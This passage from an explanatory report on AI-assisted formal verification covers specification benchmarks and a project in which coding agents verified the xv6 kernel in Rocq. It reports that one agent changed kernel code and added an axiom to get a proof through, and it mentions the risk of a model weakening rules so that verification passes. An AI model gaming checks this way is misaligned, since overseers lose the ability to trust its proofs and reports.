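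The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, wrote 55.1% of the specifications correctly. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so this figure doesn't show how well current models would do. Doubao scored 63% when the code in the prompt was correct and between 41% and 53% when it contained a bug, depending on the kind of bug. It seems to have copied some of the bugs into its specifications. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 49 of the tasks had correct code, and the effect was much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, the result suggests that correct code can help a model write a correct specification.

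Even in this test, people make the highest-level decisions. Li and colleagues fixed in advance the general rules that the kernel must obey, such as that a memory page with an owner is not free. They did so because a model that wrote these rules could pass verification by making them weak.

Specifications may remain difficult for longer than proofs because a model gets less feedback on them. In *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote 57% of the specifications correctly in one attempt, but only 14.67% of the proofs. However, a proof checker reports every failed proof, and Opus 5.5 went from 36% to 98% through repeated attempts. No program can detect that a specification differs from what somebody wanted unless a person has already written the answer in some other form.

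### Verifying a kernel from the start

The best evidence about the whole job of verifying software comes from a project that had no finished proof to copy. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using many copies of the coding agent Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Their framework, MachCSL, works on the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the RISC-V processor, and the proofs are in Rocq.

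The main theorem describes what a user can see. For example, if somebody types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds however eight processor cores interleave their work, and after power failures. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or that secrets cannot leak from one process to another.

The work took 102 days, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts. Half of these had 13 words or fewer, and in a typical one they asked an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. In the long prompts, they explained which abstraction to use or rejected one that an agent had proposed.

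Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and at working out which part of the kernel should control shared data. In the file system, the agents at first described every function by its effect on the raw contents of the disk, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them define files, directories and the directory tree as objects in their own right.

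Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to its goal. Each time, the researchers stopped it, discarded the work and wrote a more precise goal based on what had gone wrong. Three parts of the project, including the proof that the file system survives a crash, needed three attempts each. A benchmark made from the finished xv6 proofs would contain only the design that worked.

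The code also had bugs at the start. The project found ten in the kernel and one in its `grep` program, along with one in the processor model and one in a tool that translates the model into Lean. One of the kernel bugs let a user crash the system by creating too many links to a file. An agent trying to prove a function correct had not noticed a bug in it, and changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem. A model working on an ordinary proof task never faces this situation, because its code has already passed verification.

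Rocq could also accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Near the end, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it did not cover data recovery. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they had not read in full.

Agents can also do some of the design work, at least when people organise a review of it. One agent spent about two days on a flawed design for the kernel's disk cache. Two other agents then reviewed its plans, and after about ten rounds of criticism in a few hours, the first agent completed the proofs in two more hours.

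After finishing the Rocq version, the researchers asked an agent to port everything to Lean. This task resembled a proof benchmark because the specifications, invariants and definitions were already settled. The port needed far less supervision than the original work, and the Lean version was about half as long. The agent also had the Rocq proofs to translate, so its job was easier than a normal proof task. Still, the difference in supervision suggests that much of the human effort in the original project went into decisions that have already been made in a finished project.

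### Why automating proofs still matters

Proofs take enough of the work to be worth automating, even if people continue to write the specifications. Li and colleagues put the specification of seL4 at seven person-months and its verification at 11 person-years, about 19 times as much effort. Klein and colleagues' figure of 20 person-years would make the difference larger. Some of that time presumably went into finding invariants and revising definitions, so a model that only wrote proofs would not have saved all of it.

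The xv6 project suggests how much labor can be saved. If both researchers had worked on nothing else for 102 days, the total would be just under seven person-months, about what seL4's specification alone took. The comparison is rough, because seL4 is a larger kernel with a different theorem, and its developers used the tools of the 2000s. The xv6 researchers also paid less than $3,000 for flat-rate Claude subscriptions meant for heavy use, plus the cost of several cloud computers. Even at ten cents per million tokens, the 174 billion tokens that the agents read would have cost over $17,000.

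People also don't have to check every specification in a project with equal care. If an agent writes a bad specification for one function inside xv6, either the main theorem still follows or Rocq rejects its proof. The meaning of the main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions, plus the processor model and the compiled kernel. That is a lot to read, but a tiny fraction of the development's 1.6 million lines.

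Verification comes closest to being mostly proving when a specification already exists, as when engineers port a verified routine to a new processor or change a program without changing what it should do. Every change to xv6's source altered the compiled kernel and broke proofs, and the agents repaired them 26 times. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure 25 of these repairs, which took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The slowest, for which a specification had also changed, took 12.2 hours.

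Cost could still limit this kind of use. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify one function, and pay again each time they edit it. Prices vary widely between models and tasks. Opus 4.5 averaged $13.65 per task on VeruSAGE-Bench. Lwin spent $69 running GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort on the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, or about $0.69 per task.
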